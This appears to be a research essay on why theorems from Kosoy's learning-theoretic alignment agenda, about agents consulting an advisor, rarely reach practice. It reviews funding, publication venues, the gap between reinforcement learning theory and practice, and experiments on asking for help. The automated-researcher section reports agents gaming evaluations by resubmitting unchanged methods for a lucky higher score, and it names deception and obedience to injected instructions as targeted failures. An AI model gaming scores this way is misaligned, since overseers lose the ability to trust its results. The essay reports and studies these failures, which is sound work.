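Supporters of this view can excuse any delay by saying "not yet", so they should be able to say what would change their minds. Kosoy's remarks on method give little sense of what would, since she writes in the 2023 post that even researchers who try to build a theory and fail have probably learned something.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also puts theory before practice, but has made its approach easier to prove wrong. Its researchers try to estimate a neural network's average behavior from its weights, without assuming that inputs they haven't tried resemble those they have. They judge a method by whether it does at least as well as ordinary sampling for the same amount of computation. They have a method that does better for simple networks with random weights. Finding the structure that training puts into a network is harder. One ARC researcher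 admits that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of this structure, and writes that continued failure to find good toy examples "will be a huge red flag".

Kosoy's agenda could face a similar test over computation. For some priors, efficient algorithms approach the best possible policy, but those priors exclude traps. Once traps are possible, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses. The agenda needs a prior that covers realistic dangers and is still practical to compute with. If theorists proved that no such prior exists, engineers would have no guarantee to wait for. A few years without either a suitable prior or a proof of impossibility would also be a bad sign, and a worse one than in 2020 because AI provers are now available.

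Experiments could also provide evidence. Developers could publish forecasts of how often their next models will deceive people or ignore limits on what they may do. If these forecasts stayed accurate through several large increases in capability and a change of architecture, the case for needing a theory first would be much weaker.

Marcus Ogren, a supporter of the agenda who discloses that he is married to Kosoy, argues in a comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the work can help long before it is complete, by warning other researchers of pitfalls and giving them tools for parts of the alignment problem. He considers this far more likely than a provably aligned AI. If he is right, some of these benefits should be visible by now, but the advisor theorems, which date back to 2017, have had very little visible use outside other theoretical papers. Nine years is a short time for an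 agenda with only about three full-time researchers, though this defence weakens each year that others don't use the results.

### Who pays for the theory

Kosoy began this research in her free time while working in the software industry. MIRI later supported her, and then the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, enabled her to work on it full time. She named both as supporters in the 2023 interview. By then ALTER, a research organisation in Israel, had announced a prize for work on the agenda, and Kosoy was recruiting researchers through MATS, a training programme for people entering AI safety. Her scholars there later wrote about bargaining between agents and measuring the cost of computation. In a later comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she still said that the main constraint was a shortage of competent researchers, and that there were more problems ready to work on than people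 to take them.

The UK government has since taken up some of her questions. AISI's learning theory agenda is part of the Alignment Project, through which it funds outside research. The agenda cites Kosoy's work from 2022 and 2023 and calls for guarantees about agents that can run on the hardware used for the largest models. AISI wants a prior that favours simple environments and lets an agent calculate both its best plan and its Bayesian regret in time polynomial in the length of an environment's description. There are about 10³⁰ possible descriptions of 100 bits, so no agent could go through them one by one, as Kosoy's 2019 algorithm does with its hypotheses. An algorithm whose running time grew with the cube of the length would need on the order of a million steps.

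AISI also asks whether a method for supervising AI could decline to judge unsafe questions and still keep regret bounded. Liaw and Plaut have proved a bound for an agent that may abstain, though not for this kind of supervision. AISI doesn't mention an advisor or a trap in either question, and listing a question doesn't commit it to funding a particular answer. Still, a government institute has borrowed a problem statement from Kosoy's programme, which is more than anyone who trains AI systems has done with her delegation theorems.

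## The view that the work is written and published for the wrong readers

Engineers may overlook the theorems about advisors because nobody has written them up in a form engineers can use. On this view, the mathematics is good enough to try, but it still has to be explained, turned into code and tested, and that work brings little money or credit. In *Publish or perish* (2023), David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, described urging safety researchers outside universities to publish at machine learning venues. In his stylised retelling, they answered that they could already talk to everyone they wanted to reach, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they had no time or motivation to learn.

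If this view is right, uptake should rise when somebody states the results in familiar terms, and rise further when somebody supplies working code.

### How the early results looked to an outsider

In her 2017 forum posts, Kosoy coined terms such as "ε-sane" and abbreviated delegative reinforcement learning to "DRL", which most machine learning researchers read as *deep* reinforcement learning. Her 2019 paper was more conventional but reported no experiments. Her group has since added more vocabulary, such as "infra-Bayesian" for its method of reasoning with sets of probability distributions.

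Reviewers at machine learning conferences are poorly placed to understand such work. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new venue for alignment theory, describe them as rushed and weakly motivated. Reviewers also tend to look for a better score on a benchmark they know, which a theorem about traps doesn't provide.

An engineer needs a function that takes the agent's proposed action and returns "act" or "ask" within a fraction of a second. The engineer also needs a setting for how often the function may interrupt a person, and evidence that it works better than the approval prompts already in use. Plaut and colleagues' distance check comes closest to such a function, but they published it as part of a proof.

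One person who replied to Krueger had shown forum articles to people working in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others found too little code and mathematics to judge the work, and one reaction was "I can't even say it is wrong". Kosoy's posts have plenty of mathematics, so only the complaint about code applies to them. A mainstream machine learning researcher who also replied dislikes academic style but often finds research on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work appears, even harder to understand.

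### Why researchers post on forums

Kosoy told Petillo that after she began posting her ideas on LessWrong, she was invited to workshops, and MIRI eventually offered to pay her. She needed no conference paper for any of this. She had previously worked in software, mostly on computer vision, so a lack of engineering skill is unlikely to be why she didn't write the code herself.

Another researcher, who had worked full time on alignment for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper about it, defended the same choice in the replies to Krueger. They argued that, for some projects, the time spent getting results into a conference would cut the amount of useful research by half or more. They had reached neuroscientists by other means, and some people who had published peer-reviewed papers said this researcher might be the first outsider to read their work in detail. A critic answered that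 the researcher was unusually energetic in contacting people and that most others would do better with a conventional publication record.

Another explanation is that writing and publishing take too long. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in the rest of the world. Jacob Hilton of ARC says that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they don't have time to write. This explanation fits Kosoy less well, since she expected dangerous AI to take decades. Kirchner and colleagues noted that the emphasis on speed leaves the literature scattered and hard for newcomers to enter.

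Critics also accuse alignment researchers of ignoring other people's work. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), from a conference on the mathematics of alignment, reports that some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy, neglect earlier literature and repeat work already done, while some alignment researchers think academics are slow and unwilling to confront the hard problems. It finds substantial truth in many of these criticisms. In Kosoy's case the charge of neglect is only partly fair. She credited Clouse, and the paper she missed, by Maillard and colleagues, came out in the same year as hers.

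Krueger also suggested, calling the thought cynical, that researchers who don't publish have a "moat": newcomers must come and talk to them, and nobody more skilled turns up to make their work obsolete. He added that he was not accusing anyone of bad motives. Others replied that anyone can follow a link to a forum, and that researchers who find academic writing tedious may exaggerate how much effort it takes. Exaggerated effort is a more plausible explanation than a moat in Kosoy's case, because she has tried to attract newcomers. She has posted video lectures on her agenda and asked on the forum whether people would want a mentorship programme.

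### From theorem to tool

The first step in translating a theorem is to restate the problem in standard terms, which can be expensive. Issa Rice logged 89 hours turning a forum post about agent foundations into a preprint, and a co-author spent another 20 to 60. At $150 an hour, that work would cost about $16,000 to $22,000. The paper was conceptual, and recasting a long proof would presumably take longer. Typesetting is much cheaper, at around $200 for one post, but it doesn't guarantee acceptance even on a preprint server. arXiv's moderators rejected one technical post twice, the second time after its author had put it into the usual format.

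Theorists who want academic posts have a reason to do this step. Kosoy now has such a reason, since she is a doctoral student working on the same research in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Israel.

Next, someone has to replace the parts that no computer can handle. In Kosoy's algorithm, for example, several trained models could replace the list of hypotheses. This takes someone who can train neural networks and knows which parts of the proof matter most. Neither theorists nor experimenters gain much from it. The theorist loses the guarantee and so has no theorem to publish. The experimenter gets a method much like existing ones based on disagreement between models, and may struggle to convince a reviewer that it is new.

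Academics have better reasons to build a test environment where errors are permanent and help is scarce, because every group that uses a benchmark cites it. The translator must then compare the method with baselines, such as an agent that asks at random, one that asks when its own confidence is low, and one that needs approval for every action. A simple confidence threshold may work just as well, which would be useful to know but would do little for the translator's career. Finally, someone has to maintain the code as models and tools change, which earns almost no academic credit. A company would maintain code that it relied on, but probably for its own use.

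The Alignment Journal's founders estimate that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000, including salaries. Approximating one theorem, building a test and running the comparison would plausibly take about as much work as one paper. Kosoy reports in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding request on the website Manifund, that she and Appel spent about $400,000 the previous year. One such project would therefore take between an eighth and a half of their budget, which Kosoy's group could hardly spare.

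Kosoy sought money to hire a third researcher, who would have written papers on the theory, but raised none. She named three ways the project might fail: she might find nobody suitable, the person might lack the skill, or the research direction might prove unsuccessful. She did not mention that the papers might be correct but go unused.

Krueger suggested that funders make grants conditional on "legible outputs", meaning work that outsiders can read and assess. One critic objected that thousands of academics already work under that condition and asked what a dozen more would change. A supporter replied that publication is a public good. Most of the benefit goes to other people, so researchers who consider only their own interests will publish too little. Others proposed paying someone to convert the best forum posts into papers full-time, since a specialist would have to learn the conventions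 of academic writing only once.

Sequent, a new nonprofit, might employ such people. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, an alignment theory organisation, founded it to pursue a portfolio of under-resourced research. It is not yet clear whether that portfolio will include translation.

### Whether clearer writing has helped

Plaut, Zhu and Russell's paper is the best test of this view so far. They stated a problem close to Kosoy's in the ordinary language of online learning, and ICML accepted the paper. The known follow-up work, which includes some experiments, comes mostly from people around Plaut.

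Other groups have had little time since the conference, but they have had almost three years since the preprint, if experimental researchers follow preprints as closely as they say. The lack of wider uptake therefore counts against the simplest version of the view, in which unfamiliar language is the main obstacle. It is much weaker evidence about unpaid labour, because Plaut and his co-authors completed only the first step. Nobody has yet taken one of these theorems through all five steps, so nobody knows whether people would use a full translation.

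Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper shows that Kosoy can write for an academic audience. It generalises a framework from mainstream learning theory called decision making with structured observations. Kosoy announced it on the forum as "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory", but the paper is titled *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, and any learning theorist would recognise the word "robust". The change may have helped the work reach other theorists, but experimenters have shown no comparable interest. However, the paper has been out for only 20 months, and its inefficient algorithm gives them little to try.

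*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, from a neighbouring branch of theory, offers another comparison. It concerns methods that infer a reward function from human behaviour or judgements, including the method developers use to train chat models. Its author wrote a series of papers on these questions during a doctorate at Oxford, using the field's standard terms, then began a sequence of accessible summaries and planned a list of open problems for newcomers. The author calls the agenda very tractable but says that "not many people work on it".

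Some people respond to this research by asking whether language models have made reinforcement learning outdated. The author answers that imitation keeps a system close to what people can already do, so developers who want to go further will need to optimise some kind of reward. The question suggests that people may turn away because of the subject, before the quality of the writing has any effect. One weakness of the comparison is that the remark about how few people work on the agenda comes from the first post in the sequence, before the summaries could have attracted anyone.

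### Venues for alignment theory

ILIAD's organisers tried to create a venue for this kind of work after their first conference, which about 120 people attended in 2024. They published nine workshop papers more than eight months later. Everyone who submitted a paper had to review two others, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers called reviewing "an onerous burden" but judged the papers good enough to continue, and they planned to pay reviewers for the second issue.

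The experiment led to the Alignment Journal. In *An alignment journal* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026), the managing editors said they wanted work that needs more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but doesn't fit a machine learning conference. The journal later named Kosoy as a senior editor. Another senior editor is Benjamin Van Roy, a Stanford professor who leads a reinforcement learning team at Google DeepMind. The journal planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, so it is too early to judge its influence.

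The journal's rules favour some parts of translation over others. Editors will accept "insightful translational and synthesis work" even if it isn't new in the strict sense, which gives theorists a reason to restate old results. They also want negative results, including counterexamples to claimed guarantees. But they will normally reject a paper that only presents a benchmark, or one that judges a training technique mainly by its performance. Researchers could submit a test of whether local generalization holds for real language-model agents, but they would probably have to go elsewhere with a paper that only built the test environment and ranked ten methods on it.

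The journal also plans to pay a reviewer of each accepted paper to write one to three paragraphs on the paper's strengths, its weaknesses and who should read it. Under one proposed scale, reviewers would earn $100 plus $20 a page, excluding appendices, with a $300 bonus for writing this summary. Excellent reviews would earn double the base rate, and fast ones extra. For a paper like Appel and Kosoy's, with 13 pages of results and 70 of proofs, the base payment would be $360 if the proofs counted as an appendix and $1,760 if they didn't. The editors expect to adjust the scale, and long proofs are an obvious reason to do so.

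One reader objected that the announcement was itself written for LessWrong, and pointed to phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" and "credibly status-accruing". The editors answered that this was just how they tended to talk, and promised more conventional wording.

Even if the journal succeeds, its first readers will probably be alignment researchers and theorists in nearby fields. Engineers may not look for new methods in any journal. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts.

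### Automated researchers

Much of the translation may soon take far less work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a system that surveys a body of research, then invents, codes and tests ways to fix a model's behaviour. The study covers ten failures, including flattery, deception and obedience to malicious instructions hidden in a document.

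For each failure, four AI agents first compile a survey of earlier methods. Five more, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chooses a method and writes a short paper about it, with at least five references, before seeing any results. A monitoring model checks that the code matches the paper. The agent then trains a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scores the outcome on several benchmarks. The agents share their results and code, so they can build on one another's methods.

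The best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The team also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the failures. The system found better ideas for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison gives the system an advantage, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after a test, while the system's result is the best of about 150 attempts.

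Each agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the processors used for training. One human researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. A method that does well in such a system could evidently reach a commercial model quickly.

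The methods that Chen and colleagues highlight come from the experimental literature. On flattery, 98 per cent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper about synthetic data. On power-seeking, 95 per cent trained the model to prefer some responses to others, mostly with direct preference optimization, which has a mathematical derivation that doesn't involve a regret bound. None of the ten failures involves traps or a limited number of questions to an advisor. The closest is answering confidently instead of admitting uncertainty, but there a wrong answer doesn't affect what the model can do later.

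On their own, the agents tend to settle on whatever method dominates the literature on a failure, so they are unlikely to pick up a theorem that few people cite. But a person can also give the system an idea to start from. The system is instructed to implement the idea faithfully, measure it, improve it, and abandon it if something else clearly wins. A theorist could describe Kosoy's safety check or Plaut and colleagues' distance rule to it in a page of plain English. The approximations and the comparison with baselines might then take days instead of months. In the study, starting from human ideas did not improve the system's results, although none of those ideas concerned asking for help.

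People would still have to provide the test environment first, since Chen and colleagues leave them to choose or build the benchmarks and point out that the agents have nothing to improve without one. A realistic test of permanent errors might also need long runs, and they warn that failures which appear only after days of work would slow the system down. The test would also need close supervision, because the monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

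A benchmark score also doesn't measure whether an approximation keeps the property that made the original theorem true. A person, or a more reliable AI, would have to judge that. An engineer might not mind losing that property as long as the method worked. If the agents replaced the theorist's rule with a simple confidence threshold because it scored higher, the engineer would have a better tool, but the theorem would still go unused.

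## The view that most reinforcement learning theory shares this fate

Practitioners use little reinforcement learning theory of any kind, including theorems that well-known academics have published in leading venues. If this fully explains why they rarely use learning-theoretic alignment results, no explanation specific to alignment is needed. Kosoy's forum posts, vocabulary and long-term plan would make no difference, because practitioners would not have used a theorem about traps whoever had proved it.

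Much of the evidence for this view comes from theorists. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues are optimistic about theory but write that it plays little part in everyday deep learning and that people found most training methods by trial and error. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a tutorial on algorithms with strong guarantees, acknowledges that practitioners often choose methods without optimal guarantees because those methods work better on complicated problems.

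### The best bounds and the most popular algorithms

Theorists have largely settled how small regret can be in finite episodic MDPs. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a version of Monotonic Value Propagation (MVP) has regret of at most order √(SAH³K), up to logarithmic factors, after K episodes of H steps, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. No algorithm can guarantee a better rate, and earlier algorithms matched it only after a very large number of episodes.

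MVP counts how often it has tried each action in each state and estimates the transition probabilities from what happened. It then adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action, larger for actions it has seldom tried, and follows whichever plan looks best. Theorists call this optimism. If a little-known action turns out well, the agent gains reward, and if not, the bonus shrinks and the agent moves on. (Where there are traps, this habit is fatal, because the agent seeks out actions it knows little about.)

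Two of the best-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms explore by chance. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a neural network assigns a probability to each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. In deep Q-learning (DQN), a network estimates the long-run value of each action, and the agent usually takes the best one but sometimes picks at random. If only one sequence of 50 choices between two actions earns a reward, random play finds it about once in 10¹⁵ episodes.

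Practitioners rely on algorithms that are exponentially slow in the worst case. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write that PPO and related methods have been central to the successes of deep reinforcement learning, but that the statistical foundations of these methods are considerably less developed than those of the approaches the book covers.

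The best bounds are also far too large to guide practice. To come within ε of the best possible reward per episode, MVP needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes. For a game with 10 million states, 18 actions and 200 steps per episode, coming within 5 per cent of a maximum reward of 200 would take about 14 trillion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Optimism with neural networks

A camera image or a page of text almost never recurs exactly, so an agent's visit count for each would rarely exceed one. Designers can replace the counts with a neural network's estimate of its own uncertainty. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, studied why this approach often fails.

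One problem is that neural networks can be confident where they have no data. In a small test, ten networks trained on clusters of data points agreed with one another even in the gaps between the clusters, so an agent that looked for disagreement would have found nothing to explore there. Another problem is that the agent has to take into account uncertainty about places it can only reach later. If a distant room is unexplored, the agent should value the corridor leading to it, and it learns such values from its own estimates of later states. Some methods represent uncertainty with random functions, which added noise to these estimates. The values the agent is trying to learn also keep changing, because a place stops being novel once the agent has been there. In a maze, more and more of the network's neurons became inactive and the agent stopped reaching new places.

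Their own algorithm, DEVOTE, addresses all of these faults. Its uncertainty grows with distance from the data, it learns about reward and novelty separately, and it periodically resets part of its networks. It explored more widely and earned more reward than strong competing algorithms on difficult simulated control tasks. Optimism can therefore work with neural networks, but Diaz-Bone and colleagues had to redesign much of the algorithm, and the bound for MVP does not cover the redesigned version. DEVOTE also needs distance to be a meaningful measure of similarity, as does Plaut and colleagues' check for unfamiliar states.

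Researchers have also tried optimism on language models. Developers often train a reward model on human judgements, then train the language model to score well on it without drifting too far from its original behaviour. One earlier method added an exploration bonus when training the reward model. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that, with the usual penalty for drifting, this bonus leads to the same set of policies as no bonus.

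### Assumptions outside the alignment field

Mainstream reinforcement learning theorems make demanding assumptions too. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that many results assume realizability or Bellman completeness. Bellman completeness requires that, for any value function the learner can represent, it can also represent the result of one more step of planning. Adding to the functions the learner can represent can break this condition, so a more flexible network doesn't necessarily help. *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, a theorist's blog post, gives reliance on Bellman completeness as the main reason theory is at odds with practice.

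Even the basic model is often a poor description of what researchers run. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) illustrates this with the standard Atari benchmark. A single screen doesn't show the full state, so researchers give the agent several recent frames. Most also clip every reward to between −1 and 1, which makes a reward of 1,000 look the same as a reward of 1. Some software libraries end an episode when the player loses a life and others don't, and this setting alone can greatly change the results. Castro adds that an algorithm's performance often depends mostly on its settings rather than its mathematical properties. DQN, for instance, improved significantly when researchers replaced the method that updates its network.

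Loose safety guarantees are common as well. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which studies agents that a recovery system can rescue, contains a bound with a leading factor of about 200,000. It uses the bound only to identify a quantity that designers should reduce, and its experiments support that advice. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments that did not meet some of its theorems' assumptions and achieved more safety than the theorems guaranteed. Both papers include experiments as well as loose theorems, while Kosoy's 2019 paper has no experiments.

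### The effective horizon

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tested whether theory could at least predict which problems deep reinforcement learning would solve. Many bounds depend on quantities, such as the number of states, that nobody had calculated for many popular benchmarks. So they wrote a program that went through every state and recorded the reward and next state for each action.

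They did this for 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen video games and 33 small grid worlds. In all 155 environments, the same action in the same state always had the same result. Episodes lasted from 10 to 200 steps, and the researchers shortened some games to keep the tables manageable. They then ran PPO and DQN for 5 million steps in each environment, or at least 25,000 episodes. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

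The table compares five bounds with PPO's results. T is the number of steps in an episode. L is the number of episodes of random play needed for an even chance of trying every action in every state, and W is how many steps ahead the agent has to consider rewards. The typical error is the median factor, across the environments PPO solved, by which a bound differed from the number of steps PPO took.

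| Bound on the number of steps | Rank correlation with PPO's steps | Typical error | Correct predictions of whether PPO would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, T·A^T/2 | 0.24 | 72 billion times | 63% |
| Random coverage, T·L | 0.35 | 6.3 million times | 72% |
| Planning window, T²·A^W | 0.69 | 110,000 times | 75% |
| Optimistic exploration, S·A·T | 0.26 | 20 times | 67% |
| Effective horizon, T²·A^H | 0.81 | 31 times | 86% |

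Always predicting success would have been right 61 per cent of the time, so the worst-case and optimistic bounds added little. The percentages also make every bound look more accurate than it is, because the researchers chose the cut-off between predicted success and failure that best fitted the results. The optimistic bound was about the right size but ranked the environments poorly. It describes agents that explore systematically, which PPO does not do.

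The researchers based their own measure on an unexpected pattern in the tables. In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would earn the most reward if followed by random actions until the end of the episode. PPO solved 77 per cent of these environments, but only 29 per cent of the others.

They built a simple algorithm on this observation. It tries every sequence of k actions, finishes the episode m times with random actions after each sequence, and commits to the first action of the sequence with the highest average reward. It then does the same for the next step. With A possible actions and episodes of T steps, this takes T²·A^k·m steps in total, or T²·A^H, where H = k + log_A m. The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives the algorithm at least a 50% chance of finding the best policy.

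When an episode consists of 20 choices between two actions and only one sequence earns a reward, random play after a correct first move succeeds about once in 524,000 tries. The algorithm therefore needs a huge number of trials, and the effective horizon H is close to 20. If every correct action earns a point, H stays small even in long episodes. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps, while the effective-horizon bound is at most about 180 million. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

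The effective horizon was less successful at predicting how much intermediate rewards would speed up an agent's learning. For PPO, its predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual changes, compared with 0.20 for the planning window. For DQN, the planning window did better, with a correlation of 0.70 compared with 0.35. Calculating the effective horizon also requires a complete table of the environment, and the measure doesn't account for a network's ability to apply what it has learned to similar states.

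In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added randomness by making each environment repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, and replaced the averages with neural networks. The new algorithm, SQIRL, solved 69 of the 155 environments, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO, and solved none that both of the others failed to solve. They present it mainly as a tool for understanding deep reinforcement learning, because it needs much more tuning than PPO or DQN.

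Later work has not moved beyond research. *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (2024) relies on a similar link between random play and optimal actions. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), Lefebvre and Durand found support for the idea that agents may do better with a shorter planning horizon, and compared one of their concepts with the effective horizon. The 2023 study therefore explains some of what practitioners do but does not give them a new method.

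It also suggests that practitioners can ignore theorems about exploration because their environments are much easier than the worst case. But these environments restart after every episode, so PPO's success in them is no reason to ignore theorems about traps.

### What theorists said in 2025 and 2026

*Use of Learning Theory*, an earlier blog post, already reports a complaint that theory is "only useful for getting papers published". The post disputes this, but grants that worst-case bounds tend to be loose and that the most direct ways of applying theory can fail.

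The organisers of the 2024 ICML workshop *Aligning Reinforcement Learning Experimentalists and Theorists* (ARLET) wrote that when theorists design for unlikely worst cases, the resulting algorithms can do badly on practical tasks, and that practitioners' specialised fixes may not work on other problems. A second workshop followed at NeurIPS in December 2025. In the abstract for his ARLET talk, Nan Jiang, a theorist at the University of Illinois, wrote that outsiders' picture of the theory is out of date, and that theorists take many of their most useful insights for granted or bury them between the lines of technical papers, so that even junior theorists miss them. If he is right, mainstream theorists also have trouble reaching practitioners, although they use standard terms and publish at the main conferences, so forum culture can't be the only reason learning-theoretic alignment results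 rarely reach practice.

Another speaker, Andrew Wagenmaker of Berkeley, was more hopeful. He described two robotics projects, one using simulation and the other human demonstrations, in which theory supplied the main idea for how to prepare a policy for further learning. The abstract of an ICML tutorial, *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?*, makes a similar case for the theory of training networks. It concedes that theorists often propose algorithms nobody adopts, but argues that some simple ideas explain many of engineers' choices and might have saved them a lot of trial and error.

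Simon and colleagues also say that theory is already useful in some areas, such as choosing settings for large models. They expect the most useful theory to predict what typically happens during training, and they prefer accurate averages to rigorous worst-case bounds. Regret bounds are usually worst-case, so advisor theorems would benefit little if this expectation proved right. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, would judge an idea by the patterns it predicts in modern models, and would test it with both theorems and benchmarks. By that standard, even if an agent's regret bound is vacuous, a theorist could ask whether the agent makes fewer irreversible mistakes when it consults a person about unfamiliar actions.

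Chen, Chi and colleagues defend studying small, finite problems much as Kosoy defends her toy models. They call it an indispensable first step and say that extending the theory to deep neural networks will take fundamentally new ideas. Theorists settled the limits for several major kinds of finite MDP only very recently, after decades of work, so slow progress on the harder problem with traps is no surprise.

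### General or special cause

Comparing alignment theorems with similar theorems by mainstream theorists would show whether the alignment theorems are a special case. If practitioners use both about equally, the general gap between reinforcement learning theory and practice is enough to explain the neglect. If they use the alignment theorems less, something else also contributes, such as unfamiliar terms, the choice of venue or a lack of experiments. The comparison can't distinguish the general gap from the explanation that the results are unusable as they stand, because loose bounds and unrealistic assumptions help cause that gap.

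The closest comparison is between Kosoy's 2019 paper and one by Maillard and colleagues from the same year. Neither paper's algorithm has visibly reached practice, as we would expect if most reinforcement learning theory shares this fate, although an experimental paper does mention the work of Maillard and colleagues in passing.

One mainstream paper and one alignment paper, both unused, are very weak evidence for either explanation. If practitioners eventually adopt one in twenty mainstream theorems of this kind, and alignment theorems do equally well, there is a 90 per cent chance that neither paper is adopted. If practitioners adopt mainstream theorems at that rate but never adopt alignment theorems, the chance is 95 per cent. If alignment theorems also had a one-in-twenty chance of adoption, the probability that none was adopted would fall below 5 per cent only with 59 or more theorems,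 and there are only a handful of theorems about advisors.

Citations in experimental papers would be a more sensitive measure than adoption because they are more common. Someone could match Plaut, Zhu and Russell's paper with other ICML 2025 theory papers on similar subjects with similarly few experiments, then count each paper's citations in experimental papers over several years. The result would be little evidence about Kosoy's forum posts, though, since the paper appeared at a mainstream venue, uses standard terms and has a famous co-author.

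## What happened when asking for help was tested on trained agents

Benjamin Plaut, who led both theoretical papers on asking a mentor for help, also worked on three experimental studies of agents that can hand over control or stop. These studies are where the theory is most likely to have reached experiments. The theorem by Plaut and colleagues provides a guarantee for an agent that asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar, measures similarity exactly and learns from the mentor's answers.

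### The agent that ran past the coin

The earliest study, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The agents trained on levels where the coin was always next to a wall at the far right. When the coin was moved to random places, they still played skilfully but usually ran past it to the end of the level. They had learned to go right, which during training worked as well as going to the coin. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but a designer can only do this after guessing what will change.

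*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested asking for help instead. The researchers trained one agent with PPO on the original levels and a second, the "expert", on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played the changed levels, and at each step it could take its own action or use the expert's. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and any other outcome, such as hitting a monster or running out of time, earned nothing. Each experiment covered 1,000 levels.

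Five methods decided when to ask for help based on the agent's confidence in its own action. One asked whenever the probability of the agent's most probable action fell below a threshold. The team set the thresholds using the training levels. For example, if that probability was below 0.4 on a fifth of training steps, a threshold of 0.4 would make the agent ask on about a fifth of steps in the new levels too.

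All five methods did better than no help, even when the agent asked very rarely, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent asked mostly after it had reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it came to the coin. Apparently it became unsure only when it reached the place where levels usually ended and the level didn't end. In a game where mistakes are more dangerous, asking at that point would often be too late.

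Two more methods used Deep SVDD, a standard anomaly detector that scores an input by its distance from the centre of the training data. It did barely better than the confidence methods when applied to the screen, and clearly better when applied to the agent's internal features. Even then, the researchers found no connection between the coin's appearance and the agent's requests for help.

An agent that asked for help at random did about as well as the anomaly detectors and significantly better than the confidence methods, probably because it tended to ask early. An agent that asks with probability 0.1 at each step has an 88 per cent chance of asking at least once in its first 20 steps, when the coin may still be ahead of it.

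To see how much better the timing of help requests could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the changed levels themselves, which a designer normally couldn't do. Both did far better than every other method. One controller took the screen image as input and asked for help on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other took only the first agent's internal features as input and asked on 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without it, mostly near ledges, where the coin often was. The internal features seem not to have represented the coin at all.

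Local generalization, the theorists' assumption about similar situations, fails in this case. If a screen with a coin and a screen without one produce the same internal features, the distance between them is zero, yet the expert may stop in one and jump in the other. Plaut and colleagues point out that a suitable encoding would distinguish the two screens, but the agent's own encoding, the most convenient one here, did not.

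The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues also asks at random, but it learns from the answers. The CoinRun agent did not learn from them, and the expert's action simply replaced its own for one step. An agent like this that asks on 10 per cent of steps will do so for as long as it runs, so the number of questions grows linearly. The CoinRun researchers listed learning from the answers as future work. Their 22 references include no theorem about asking for help, although Plaut had published one as a preprint eight months earlier.

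### Nineteen environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to three grid worlds, eleven video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"), pairs a novice that has mastered its training tasks with an expert on a changed version of those tasks. A controller decides at each step which of the two acts. The designer must choose the controller before the novice meets either the expert or the new tasks.

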